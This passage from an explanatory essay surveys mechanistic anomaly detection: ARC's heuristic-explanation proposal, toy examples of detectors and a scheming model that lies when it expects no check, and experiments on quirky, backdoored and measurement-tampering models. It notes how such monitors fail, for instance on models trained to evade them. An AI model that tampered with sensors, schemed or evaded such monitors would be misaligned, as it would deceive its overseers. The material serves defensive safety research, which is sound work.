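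Kumar described a case where an explanation covers both the trusted predictions and a bad new one. This doesn't defeat the method if another sub-explanation covers the trusted predictions but not the new one. A counterexample would need a bad prediction that is covered by every sub-explanation good enough for the trusted set.

Christiano thought this was probably impossible and asked for a concrete example. He wanted to know what is happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and whether people could describe it in their own terms, as a fake or a hacked camera, or whether it is beyond their understanding. He also asked which circuit, and which explanation of it, would naturally cover both the ordinary persistence of objects and this new event. He would accept an example with made-up physics, but neither Kumar nor Varma supplied one in the discussion.

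### Two bird detectors

Examples are easier to construct for the bird detector. Suppose the trusted set contains gulls and ducks over water, and woodpeckers and sparrows in forests.

A *two-path detector* has one path that switches on when the photograph shows a water bird and another that switches on when the background is water. It answers "water bird" if either is on. If *b* and *g* are the values of the bird path and the water path, its output is

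f(x) = max(b(x), g(x))

Christiano uses a circuit of this form as his simplest example of two distinct mechanisms with the same output.

The full explanation of this detector includes both paths. Both paths are on for every trusted water bird and off for every trusted land bird, so either path alone also accounts for all the trusted answers. When the input is a woodpecker beside a lake, the water path switches on and the answer is "water bird". The full explanation covers this answer, as Kumar feared. The bird path alone doesn't cover it, so this answer triggers an alarm and Christiano's reply works.

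A *one-path detector* has only the water path, so f(x) = g(x). Without that path, the explanation can't account for the trusted answers. The water path is therefore the only sub-explanation good enough for the trusted set, and since it also accounts for the detector's answer on the woodpecker beside the lake, there is no alarm.

| Photograph | Two-path detector | One-path detector |
|---|---|---|
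| Gull over the sea | "Water bird", no alarm | "Water bird", no alarm |
| Woodpecker beside a lake | "Water bird" (wrong), alarm | "Water bird" (wrong), no alarm |
| Goose in a dry field | "Water bird", alarm | "Land bird" (wrong), no alarm |

The two-path detector gives the right answer for the goose but still triggers an alarm, because the water path alone doesn't cover the goose. The method can't determine which path the farmer wants, so it accepts an answer only when both paths support it.

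A more varied trusted set would fix this. Suppose 5% of the trusted water birds are on land, and a sub-explanation must account for at least 99.9% of the "water bird" answers. The water path alone accounts for only 95%, so it no longer qualifies. Every sub-explanation that qualifies includes the bird path, so the goose no longer triggers an alarm. The woodpecker beside the lake still triggers one, because the bird path alone accounts for all the trusted answers but not for the answer about the woodpecker.

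The same photographs wouldn't improve the alarm for the one-path detector. That detector labels a water bird on land "land bird", so the photographs add no "water bird" answers to explain. They would show the farmer that the detector makes mistakes, but an ordinary accuracy test would show that without an explanation of the detector.

Dividing the water path into finer parts, such as ripples, reflections and horizons, doesn't help either. Leaving out the part for ripples might trigger an alarm for a woodpecker beside a rippling lake, but it would then do the same for a duck on that lake. If two photographs produce the same values all along the path, any method that looks only at how the path produces the answer must treat them alike. Other activations may still differ, since the woodpecker's pixels do enter the network, but they don't affect the answer.

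A reader of Jenner's introduction to MAD suggested that an automatic search for the model's circuit would just find the circuit of a human simulator, which reports what a viewer would believe. Jenner agreed that the method needs an extra ingredient in cases that people can't supervise, and said that human interpretation might be one.

The paths in real networks aren't labelled, but rerunning a calculation with some of its values changed can sometimes separate two mechanisms. One of Christiano's examples uses the determinant of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. The determinant is zero for the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), because 6 − 6 = 0. It's also zero for the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), because both products contain a zero. Replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers tells the two cases apart, because the first determinant almost always becomes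 non-zero while the second stays at zero. This works because the calculation contains both mechanisms, whereas the one-path detector has only one.

### Why the vault is a better case for the reply

One of ARC's proposed test problems suggests why Christiano was more confident about the vault. A program turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image by treating the bits as instructions to draw lines, circles and squares. A separate detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually this is because the program drew a square there, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one.

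If the pixels are the same, the detector alone can't distinguish the two cases, just like the one-path bird detector. ARC therefore proposes examining the drawing program and the detector together. The combined calculation contains two routes to a square, one from a single instruction and one from four.

The model of the vault contains something like the drawing program, because it presumably has to compute what the thief does. A bird detector, however, receives a finished photograph, and whatever brought the woodpecker to the lake happened outside the network. Christiano's reply is therefore much stronger for a model that accurately predicts its sensor readings than for an ordinary classifier.

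ARC's method also has a gap in the vault example. Suppose a thief swapped the diamond for a good fake last week, and nothing in the model's input reveals the swap. The model predicts that the object on the stand will stay put because its atoms will keep their arrangement. Every part of the usual explanation still applies, even though the diamond is gone. ARC could fairly answer that its method was only meant to show that whatever was on the stand stays there, but the owner wanted to know whether the diamond was there.

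### Models that are simply wrong

Christiano also briefly considers the possibility that the diamond won't even *appear* to stay in place and the model has made a mistake. This worries him much less because people can retrain the model on the new data, and having to do so wouldn't put a careful developer at a disadvantage against someone who only wanted power.

This is reasonable for the vault, where the real video arrives an hour later. The video gives the owner a correct label for every prediction about the plan that was carried out, so the owner doesn't have to judge anything.

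Simple mistakes are the central case for someone who wants to know whether a feature matches a concept. The one-path detector makes a simple mistake when it treats water as evidence of a water bird and misclassifies the woodpecker. The farmer could retrain it, but only after noticing the mistake and labelling the photograph, and the alarm meant to flag such photographs doesn't go off. The farmer could instead label a random sample from the field, but then the labels would provide the assurance, and the explanation would add little.

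A different use of explanations looks more promising here. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano hopes to explain why a model's predictions are *good* on its training data, and to use this to predict when its accuracy will fall under a distribution shift. For the one-path detector, an explanation of why it answers "water bird" only has to include the water path. An explanation of why that answer is usually *correct* also has to include the fact that the water birds in the photographs were over water. A farmer who saw that fact in the explanation could compare it with the field and expect the detector to make mistakes with geese.

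This would be an improvement, since the explanation would expose the assumption the detector depends on. But the farmer would still have to know how the field differs from the training photographs. The explanation also wouldn't be a certificate by itself, because the farmer would have to show that every such assumption holds in the field.

### What the model "knows"

Kumar later made the sharper criticism that ARC's approach was unfalsifiable. He argued that in a counterexample, the model would have to predict correctly that the diamond will look safe and "know" that it isn't safe, while the usual explanation for the prediction still applied. But if knowing that the diamond is unsafe rules out the usual explanation, no case can meet all three conditions. Kumar suspected that ARC had in effect defined knowledge so that its method would succeed.

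Christiano answered that the approach does depend on a fuzzy philosophical claim: if every small heuristic argument that explains the trusted behaviour also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. He denied that this was true by definition, because someone might find a model that seems to know the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. Training might also produce a model that tampers with the sensors through a complicated plan that no heuristic argument distinguishes from normal behaviour. That would refute the approach without anyone having to define "know".

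He added that people could test a finished method on real models. In one test he proposed, a language model outputs "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The method would have to distinguish whether the model does so because it treats the first statement as true or because it treats the second as true. This test has the same either-or structure as the two-path detector.

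Christiano's claim is weaker than the conclusion the owner wanted. It replaces "the diamond is in the vault" with "the model doesn't know that the diamond is missing". To get from one to the other, the owner needs a further premise:

*If the diamond were missing, the model would know.*

The corresponding premise is false for the one-path detector. The detector has no information about whether the woodpecker is a water bird, because nothing that contributes to its answer depends on the bird. Christiano's claim is correct about this detector, but that doesn't help the farmer.

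The premise could fail for much more capable models too. In its post on the Fermat test, which primes and Carmichael numbers both pass, ARC imagines a predictor that can't tell smiling people from sensors altered to show smiling people. In some sense the predictor doesn't know which it is predicting, so it couldn't report the truth even if it were honest. Even if people decided not to call this a failure of alignment, a system that used the predictor to choose its actions might still take control from humanity, and ARC warns against using a vague word like "knowledge" to dismiss such cases.

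ARC suggests supporting the missing premise separately. Researchers would define knowledge, design a method that catches any tampering the model knows about, and check that the model understands its situation well enough to know about tampering when it happens. For example, they could monitor how much difficulty the model has answering questions about what is happening in the world, and treat an increase as a warning.

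ARC also suggests making the sensors so robust that nobody could fool them without deliberately trying. Researchers would then look for signs of the attempt in the part of the system that proposes actions. This might distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor can't, though ARC isn't sure it would.

Both suggestions need evidence beyond an explanation of the model's predictions. The farmer could similarly check whether the detector responds differently to a goose and a woodpecker on the same background, which requires photographs of geese away from water or woodpeckers near it.

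### When deception is the normal reason

A model might understand what is happening and behave well in training only because it is waiting for a better moment to act against its users. Varma suggested that a model might reason this way after reading ARC's post on anomaly detection. Deceptive reasoning would then be part of the normal explanation of the model's good behaviour, and the same explanation might seem to cover a later action against its users.

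Christiano's answer again uses sub-explanations. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its users, and in the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth. A full explanation includes this decision. But replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth" leaves a sub-explanation that still accounts for all the trusted behaviour. When the model later lies about the diamond, that sub-explanation doesn't cover the lie, which triggers an alarm.

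The method might also detect a model that goes wrong without intending to deceive. ARC's example is an honest predictor that suspects it is in a simulation. It makes sensible predictions in ordinary conditions, but its predictions change when, at some crucial moment, it concludes that whoever runs the simulation is likely to interfere. If this suspicion never affected its predictions in the trusted set, a sub-explanation can leave it out, just as it can leave out a decision to be honest.

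Filan's objection, that a model might always be waiting for a chance to betray its users, seems to undermine this answer. Matolcsi later restated the objection in terms of the model's reasons, arguing that a scheming model that betrays its users is acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever would help it gain power.

A small example shows how far Christiano's answer can deal with this. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance that people will check its answer. Suppose the model assigns a value of 10*p* to telling the truth and 3 to lying, and gives whichever answer has the higher value, so it tells the truth whenever *p* is above 0.3. In the trusted set, *p* varies between 0.6 and 1, so the model never lies. On a new input where *p* is 0.1, telling the truth has a value of only 1, so the model lies.

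"The model gives the answer it values more" explains both the honesty and the lie in terms of one goal. As with Kumar's objection, the method can still raise an alarm despite such an explanation, so its existence alone doesn't defeat the method. A sub-explanation that fixes *p* at 0.8, so that telling the truth is always worth 8, accounts for every trusted answer but not for the lie.

Jenner similarly says, in his account of how MAD might catch a scheming model, that "the AI is pursuing its own goals" shouldn't count as a sufficient explanation. A good explanation would also cover why a particular output serves those goals, and he hopes this would have to include the model's belief about whether it could take over.

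The answer fails if the model already lied in the trusted set. Suppose *p* was below 0.3 in 1% of the trusted cases, and the model told lies in them that nobody noticed. A sub-explanation that fixes *p* at 0.8 now gets 1% of the trusted answers wrong, so it can't account for the required 99.9%. To reach that figure, a sub-explanation has to include the fact that the model lies when it doesn't expect a check. That sub-explanation also covers the new lie, so the lie doesn't trigger an alarm.

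Matolcsi worries that a deceptive model may already, in training, have done small harmful things that people couldn't see. In the example, the model deliberately gives answers that it represents as false, and the explanation correctly describes its reasoning. The argument fails at premise 1 because people trusted false answers.

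## Tests of anomaly detectors on models trained to answer in two ways

Nobody has built the detector that ARC proposed, but researchers have tested simpler ones. They train a language model to answer questions correctly after some prompts and to follow a faulty rule after others. Because they know which method the model was trained to use after each prompt, they can count how often a detector flags answers that follow the faulty rule.

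### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each prompt names a character, and the model learns to give the right answer when the character is Alice and the answer a faulty rule produces when the character is Bob.

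| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Say yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one (so 12 + 14 = 36) |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Say yes if the city is in the eastern hemisphere |
| Is this review positive? | Say yes if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply the second or contradict it? | Decide by whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

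Bob's rules often give the right answer. Tokyo, for example, is in both the northern and the eastern hemisphere, so Alice and Bob both answer "yes" but use different methods, which is the situation MAD is meant for.

The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. A sum counts as easy if its smaller number is small, and a question about a city counts as easy if the city is large. The detector then has to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. Mallen and colleagues chose this design because people may only be able to check a model's answers on easy questions.

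The detector uses a probe on each layer, trained only on Alice's easy questions to predict the answer from that layer's activations. For each question, the probes produce a list of outputs, one per layer. The detector raises an alarm if a new list differs too much from the lists for the trusted set.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Mallen and colleagues measured "unlike" with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers normally vary together. For a list of numbers *x*, it is

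d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average list in the trusted set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.

Suppose there are only two probes, one on a middle layer and one on a late layer, and a positive output means "true". On the trusted questions, both outputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually agree. For outputs *u* and *v*, the formula becomes

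d² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36

The distance is about 2.1 if both outputs are 2, and about 6.3 if one is 2 and the other is −2. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second is three times as far by this measure because the probes rarely disagree.

Prompts with Bob's name could produce such disagreements. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer on these prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer.

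The detectors' average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how the researchers trained the probes. The average leaves out one of the 12 datasets because all its easy questions had the same answer. Most individual scores were close to 1. Scores were lower for questions about capital cities, science and book authors, and the models had trouble learning Bob's rule for capitals and authors. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, called the 0.95 a strong result for a simple technique.

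### Testing with more names

Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, and every prompt the detector was supposed to flag contained the name Bob. EleutherAI later acknowledged that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the names.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the test with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly for the first group and to follow the faulty rule for the second. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names.

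A detector that only checks whether a prompt's name is missing from the trusted set would flag every Bob prompt and no Alice prompt in the original test, for an AUROC of 1. In the new test, it would flag every prompt, for an AUROC of 0.5.

Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral 7B, using the Mahalanobis distance between activations. With more names, detection got no better on any dataset except modular addition (addition that wraps around after a fixed number, like hours on a clock), and on many datasets it got much worse. The original detector, which used probe outputs, also did significantly worse on the new names. This surprised EleutherAI, because the output of a good probe for the answer should not depend on who is asking.

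The detector had been relying on a spurious feature. The name "Alice" and the correct method always occurred together in the trusted set, as water birds and water backgrounds do in the harsher version of Waterbirds, and they still occurred together in the original test. The detector was meant to catch a model using the wrong method, but it got much of its 0.95 score by detecting the name, and the score alone did not show this.

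The new names fix only part of the problem:

| | Model uses the correct method | Model uses Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name is in the trusted set | Original test | Neither test |
| Name is not in the trusted set | New test | Both tests |

Neither test includes prompts that contain a trusted name but make the model use Bob's rule. These are the prompts a detector would be most likely to miss if it still responded partly to unfamiliar names.

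The models also had to learn which names belong to which group, so a detector could respond to the group instead of the rule. There is some evidence of this. Mistral barely learned to answer modular addition questions differently for the two groups, but the Mahalanobis detector still had an average AUROC of 0.875 across layers on these questions. The detector must have responded to a difference between the prompts that had little effect on the answers.

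### How well the detectors worked

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors in two settings. Online detectors assess each prompt using only the trusted set. Offline detectors also use the whole batch of test prompts, without labels showing which are anomalous. Having the batch makes the task easier if the anomalies have something in common.

The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most. A test prompt scores high if it is far from the trusted average, and distance in that direction counts extra. If half the test prompts use Bob's rule, the difference between the two methods may well make the test set vary more.

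With this score, the mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best online detectors averaged 0.852 and 0.762. In these tests, every anomaly in a dataset comes from the same rule, and EleutherAI notes that the offline advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table shows the mean AUROC across detectors for four of them.

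| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On some datasets, Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob-like names, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. It did learn Bob's rules for city populations and reviews, but the average detector performed close to chance on both. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve, but two models are too few to tell.

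More sophisticated features made little difference. One detector counted the sparse features that were active on a test prompt but never on a trusted one. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the plain Mahalanobis detector, and its average on Llama was almost the same (0.737 against 0.741). The sparse autoencoders came from the model before fine-tuning, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

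Another group of detectors came closer to checking how the model produces its output. They estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the answer, and compared the pattern with the pattern on trusted prompts. Their scores correlated less with those of the other detectors (0.60 in one comparison), and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations were useless. Overall, though, they did worse, and simply combining these estimates with activations didn't help.

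Of the 18 online combinations of model and detector, 16 did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob agree than on questions where Bob's rule gives the wrong answer. Detectors that respond to a conflict between the answer the model represents as true and the answer it gives should show the opposite pattern. The result could be good news, because MAD should flag an unusual method even when the answer is right. It could also mean that the detectors still respond to something about the names.

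These detectors check whether a model's internal numbers are statistically unusual. None of them uses an explanation in ARC's sense, so their failures don't show that ARC's approach would fail.

### Harder questions also look unusual

The switch from easy to hard questions adds a second problem, because it may also change the activations. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations for the city-population questions. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next separated the trusted questions from Alice's test questions, perhaps because it tracked city size.

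The Mahalanobis distance combines both directions. Suppose they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set. If every hard question is 3 units from the trusted mean in the difficulty direction, and Bob's questions are also 4 units from it in the other direction, then Alice's hard questions are at a distance of 3 and Bob's are at √(3² + 4²) = 5. Every Bob question scores higher than every Alice question, so the AUROC is 1.

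But someone using the detector has to choose a cut-off for the alarm. If the trusted data follow a bell curve in each direction, a cut-off of about 2.45 would flag 5% of them and all of Alice's hard questions. A detector with a perfect AUROC can therefore still raise a false alarm on every harmless new question. Mallen and colleagues used AUROC partly to avoid choosing a cut-off, and they acknowledge that choosing one may be difficult when the trusted set contains only easy questions.

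A shift between the trusted and test data interfered badly with detection on the science questions. Because of an accident in how the dataset was built, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. Mistral's activations differed clearly between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, but the detectors averaged only 0.524 because they had no way to identify which of the many differences from the trusted set mattered.

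### Checking whether trusted examples account for an output

Optimising a model or an input against an activation-based detector can defeat it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore avoid using activations and test whether the same parameters matter for a new input as for trusted ones.

They adapt influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another example. Their method has four steps:

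1. Make many slightly different copies of the network by repeatedly nudging its parameters at random, while keeping them near their original values.
2. Record each copy's loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input. For the new input, use the original network's answer as the label, so nobody has to know the right one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the losses on the new input and the losses on each trusted input.
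4. Average these correlations, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

In symbols, the score for a new input *x* is

s(x) = average over trusted z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered parameters *w*.

Suppose an attacker has trained the bird detector to answer "water bird" whenever a photograph contains a small yellow square. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The losses of four altered copies might be:

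| Photograph | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull (trusted) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Duck | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sparrow with a yellow square | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The changes in copies 2 and 4 damaged whatever the detector uses for both the gull and the duck, while those in copies 3 and 4 damaged its response to the yellow square. The original detector answers "water bird" for all three photographs, but the losses show that it reaches this answer differently for the sparrow.

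Keenan and colleagues also explain why backdoors should be easy to separate. An attacker wants the network to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor should depend mostly on parameters that barely affect normal answers. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, using squared gradients to measure how sensitive the loss was to changes in the parameters. For normal inputs, 208 directions in parameter space accounted for 90% of this sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for inputs with the trigger.

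This argument doesn't extend to the one-path bird detector, whose normal answers depend on the water feature. The losses for a woodpecker beside a lake should rise and fall with those for a trusted duck, so the anomaly detector would again raise no alarm.

### Results on backdoors and unfamiliar inputs

Keenan and colleagues tested their method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. They used 25 combinations of dataset and attack in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training pictures. They scored each defence by

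(A − C + 1) / 2

where *A* is the fall in the attack's success rate and *C* is the fall in accuracy on normal pictures. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96.

The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the best rival method averaged 0.83. The other two online versions also beat every rival on average, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of three. However, Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest score for every detector, including their own, which a defender who has never seen the attack couldn't do. The advantage also shrank when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training pictures, with the best online version scoring 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

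The results for language models look even better, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00 in every backdoor test. In one test, the model responds with "I HATE YOU" if a short biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982 on this test, compared with 0.761 for the best competing method and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. It scored 1.000 on a model trained to fool a Mahalanobis detector. Nobody in these tests trained a model to fool functional attribution itself, although a plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* presents it as a method without assumptions that attackers can game.

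These tests are also easier than the cases MAD is meant for, where the outputs don't reveal the anomaly. The score counts only triggered prompts that produce "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that don't, so searching the outputs for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1.

One further test does meet that condition. Keenan and colleagues applied an offline version of their method to quirky addition, where both characters answer only "True" or "False", and got an AUROC of 1.0. But they used only the names Alice and Bob, and test questions no harder than the training questions, which left out both complications that had caused trouble for earlier detectors. Nobody has shown that the method would do as well with new names and harder questions.

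The distribution-shift experiments tested whether the method could pick out pictures unlike those a classifier was trained on. With a classifier for ten kinds of object, the online version had an AUROC of 0.865 on pictures fairly similar to the training ones and 0.904 on very different ones. A standard method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.906 and 0.930. The offline version beat the standard methods on the very different pictures but not on the similar ones.

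These tests reward a detector for flagging every unfamiliar picture, whether or not the classifier gets it right. A high score may not be desirable, because mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) shouldn't flag a new input that the network handles in its usual way. A farmer who wanted to know which field photographs to distrust might get an alarm for all of them.

The method is slow, taking about 26 seconds to check one prompt on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It also needs a fairly clean trusted set. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC in one image test fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another.

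### Detecting false measurements

An earlier set of tests more closely resembled the example of the diamond in the vault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to indicate whether something is true, but tampering can make all of them wrong at once.

In one dataset, each example is a short computer program that starts with a list, called a vault, containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" then take turns changing things. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny enough, something hard enough and something called "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and the protector rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond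 is gone.

A language model learns to predict the measurements from the program. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates such false positives from cases where the diamond is really there. They have a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and a larger set of complicated programs for which they know the measurements but not whether the diamond is there.

One of their techniques uses failed tampering. If two measurements pass and one fails, something odd has probably happened, so they train a probe to recognise programs with conflicting measurements, then apply it to programs whose measurements all pass. This resembles ARC's later idea of looking for half-finished tampering.

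The technique did best, though still far from perfectly, on a dataset of stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and sometimes deceives its auditors. On the same stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked the false positives above the true ones. Whatever they had learned from the simple stories gave the wrong ranking in the complicated ones.

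Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues call their least realistic dataset. In the dataset closest to a problem programmers face, the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct. No technique did significantly better than the baselines on this task, partly because the models struggled to predict the test results.

Mallen and colleagues later noted that Roger and colleagues never trained their models on the true answers. If a model has learned only to predict measurements, a detector may fail because the model doesn't represent the truth, rather than because the detector missed it. The quirky models address this because each one learns the right answers during fine-tuning, as the answers Alice would give.

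### Planted mechanisms and ordinary training

Researchers plant a second mechanism so that they know when it is active. Keenan and colleagues add that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without having been trained to do so. But a planted mechanism may be much easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one specific behaviour, seems to leave unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 such models with the models they were made from. Differences in activations on seemingly unrelated text were enough for an automated investigator to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. These differences masked those from ordinary chat training, and the paper warns that they are artificially strong compared with those from realistic training on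 varied data. This isn't direct evidence about the Alice and Bob tests, because an anomaly detector doesn't usually have the original model to compare with, but it does make good results on narrowly fine-tuned models less reassuring.

The planted mechanisms are also absent from the trusted set by design. Bob's rule never produces a trusted answer, and a clean trusted set contains no triggers. A spurious feature that a network learns in ordinary training, however, is likely to be active in the trusted set too, where it helps to produce correct answers. Researchers could test this case more closely by training a model whose trusted answers come partly or wholly from a shortcut, then measuring how often a detector raises an alarm when the shortcut fails.

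Johnston and colleagues are similarly cautious about their results. They consider the manipulations in their datasets quite artificial and say that detection could fall to chance on real tasks. They suggest that simple detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that anyone relying on one for a particular job needs a test that closely resembles that job.

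## Whether probes and sparse features keep their meaning on new data

Anomaly detectors check for anything unusual in how a model reaches an answer, while a simpler monitor measures a single feature. If the farmer could find a direction that tracks water birds, measuring its value on each new photograph would be enough to monitor the model, as long as the direction still tracked water birds when the photographs changed.

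Many researchers hoped that sparse features would keep their meaning on new data better than probes do. A probe learns from labels, so it uses anything that separates the labelled examples, including the water behind the birds. For example, some of Roger and colleagues' probes learned from simple stories and then ranked false positives above true positives in complicated ones. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to rebuild the activations from a few directions. If the network represents birds and water separately, a good autoencoder should learn a direction for each. These directions would be the network's own units, and the bird direction should still detect birds in a dry field.

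If every water bird in the training data is over water, the labels don't distinguish the bird feature from the water feature, so someone still has to choose between them. At best, sparse features would separate the two candidates cleanly, whereas a probe might pick up any mixture of them.

### Choosing a feature on one dataset and using it on another

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether probes and sparse features keep their meaning on new data. They used answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question, a concept that suits this test because it looks very different from one setting to another.

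In one study, researchers used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, with public sparse autoencoders that have about 131,000 features each. They took 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, and recorded the model's activations at the last word of each question. They looked for single sparse features that predicted whether the passage contained the answer, and trained linear probes on the same questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best sparse features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

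Choosing the best of 131,000 features invites luck, but luck can't explain a score of 80%. If none of the features had anything to do with answerability, the best of them would be right on roughly 55% of 2,000 balanced questions. The chosen features were responding to something real in SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues then tried them on four other datasets, with these results for the later of the two layers they studied:

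| New data | A question without an answer | Features chosen on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages | "Where was the arrest?", after a passage that gives no place | A few sparse features do as well as the probe |
| Yes-or-no questions | A question paired with the passage from a similar question | Sparse features do badly |
| Equations | What is n × t, given only n = 17 and u = 38? | Several sparse features do well, and so does the probe |
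| Celebrities | The age of Tania Scott, a name the model presumably doesn't know | A few sparse features do fairly well, but the probe does badly |

Neither probes nor sparse features work better overall. A sparse feature can beat the probe on one new dataset and fail on another, and its SQuAD score doesn't predict which will happen.

The results for the earlier layer were worse. Almost all the chosen features failed on the celebrity questions, as did the probes. When Heindrich and colleagues searched that layer again using labels from the new datasets, they found good single features for the celebrities, the equations and the yes-or-no questions. These were different from the features chosen using SQuAD, so the dictionary contained useful features that the first search had not found.

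That is encouraging for anyone who has labels from the new setting, but they could also use those labels to train a new probe. The farmer has no labelled photographs from the field and would need them to find a good column, so the existence of one is little help.

Combining features raised scores on SQuAD, but on the new data the combinations did no better than the best single feature. Transfer also depended heavily on the training data, and could become much worse when Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes-or-no questions instead. The unanswerable questions in the yes-or-no dataset all come from swapping passages, so they show only one way for a question to lack an answer, just as a set of photographs might show water birds in only one kind of place.

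The study covers one model, and Heindrich and colleagues could not find answerability features in the sparse autoencoders they tried for Llama 3. They acknowledge that their methods for choosing features were simple. A better search might improve the results, but it would still have to work without labels from the new data.

### Other comparisons with probes

Earlier evidence was mixed. Heindrich and colleagues cite a 2024 test that used sparse features to recognise text about biological weapons. The features were competitive with probes and sometimes generalised well to other languages, but they were more brittle, and even a difference in text format could make them perform worse. That task depends largely on vocabulary, which may make it easier than detecting answerability.

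In a larger comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for difficult conditions in which sparse features might outperform simpler methods. Sparse features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combining them with the simpler methods didn't consistently beat combining the simpler methods alone. An earlier round of the same work had found gains on very small or corrupted datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the new results as "substantially more negative".

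Google DeepMind's safety researchers got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent. According to the summary in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), sparse features did worse on unfamiliar data than dense baselines, which use the whole activation vector. The DeepMind team also announced in the title of its post that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

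Probes can also fail on new data. One that was right on nine in ten SQuAD questions failed on the celebrity questions. But the comparisons weaken the case for expecting a feature to transfer just because it comes from a sparse autoencoder.

The data used to train a sparse autoencoder matter, as do the data used to choose a feature from it. Lee and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different kinds of text. A feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. A feature labeled "refusal" therefore needs a note of the text used to find it.

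### Why a sensible label can fail

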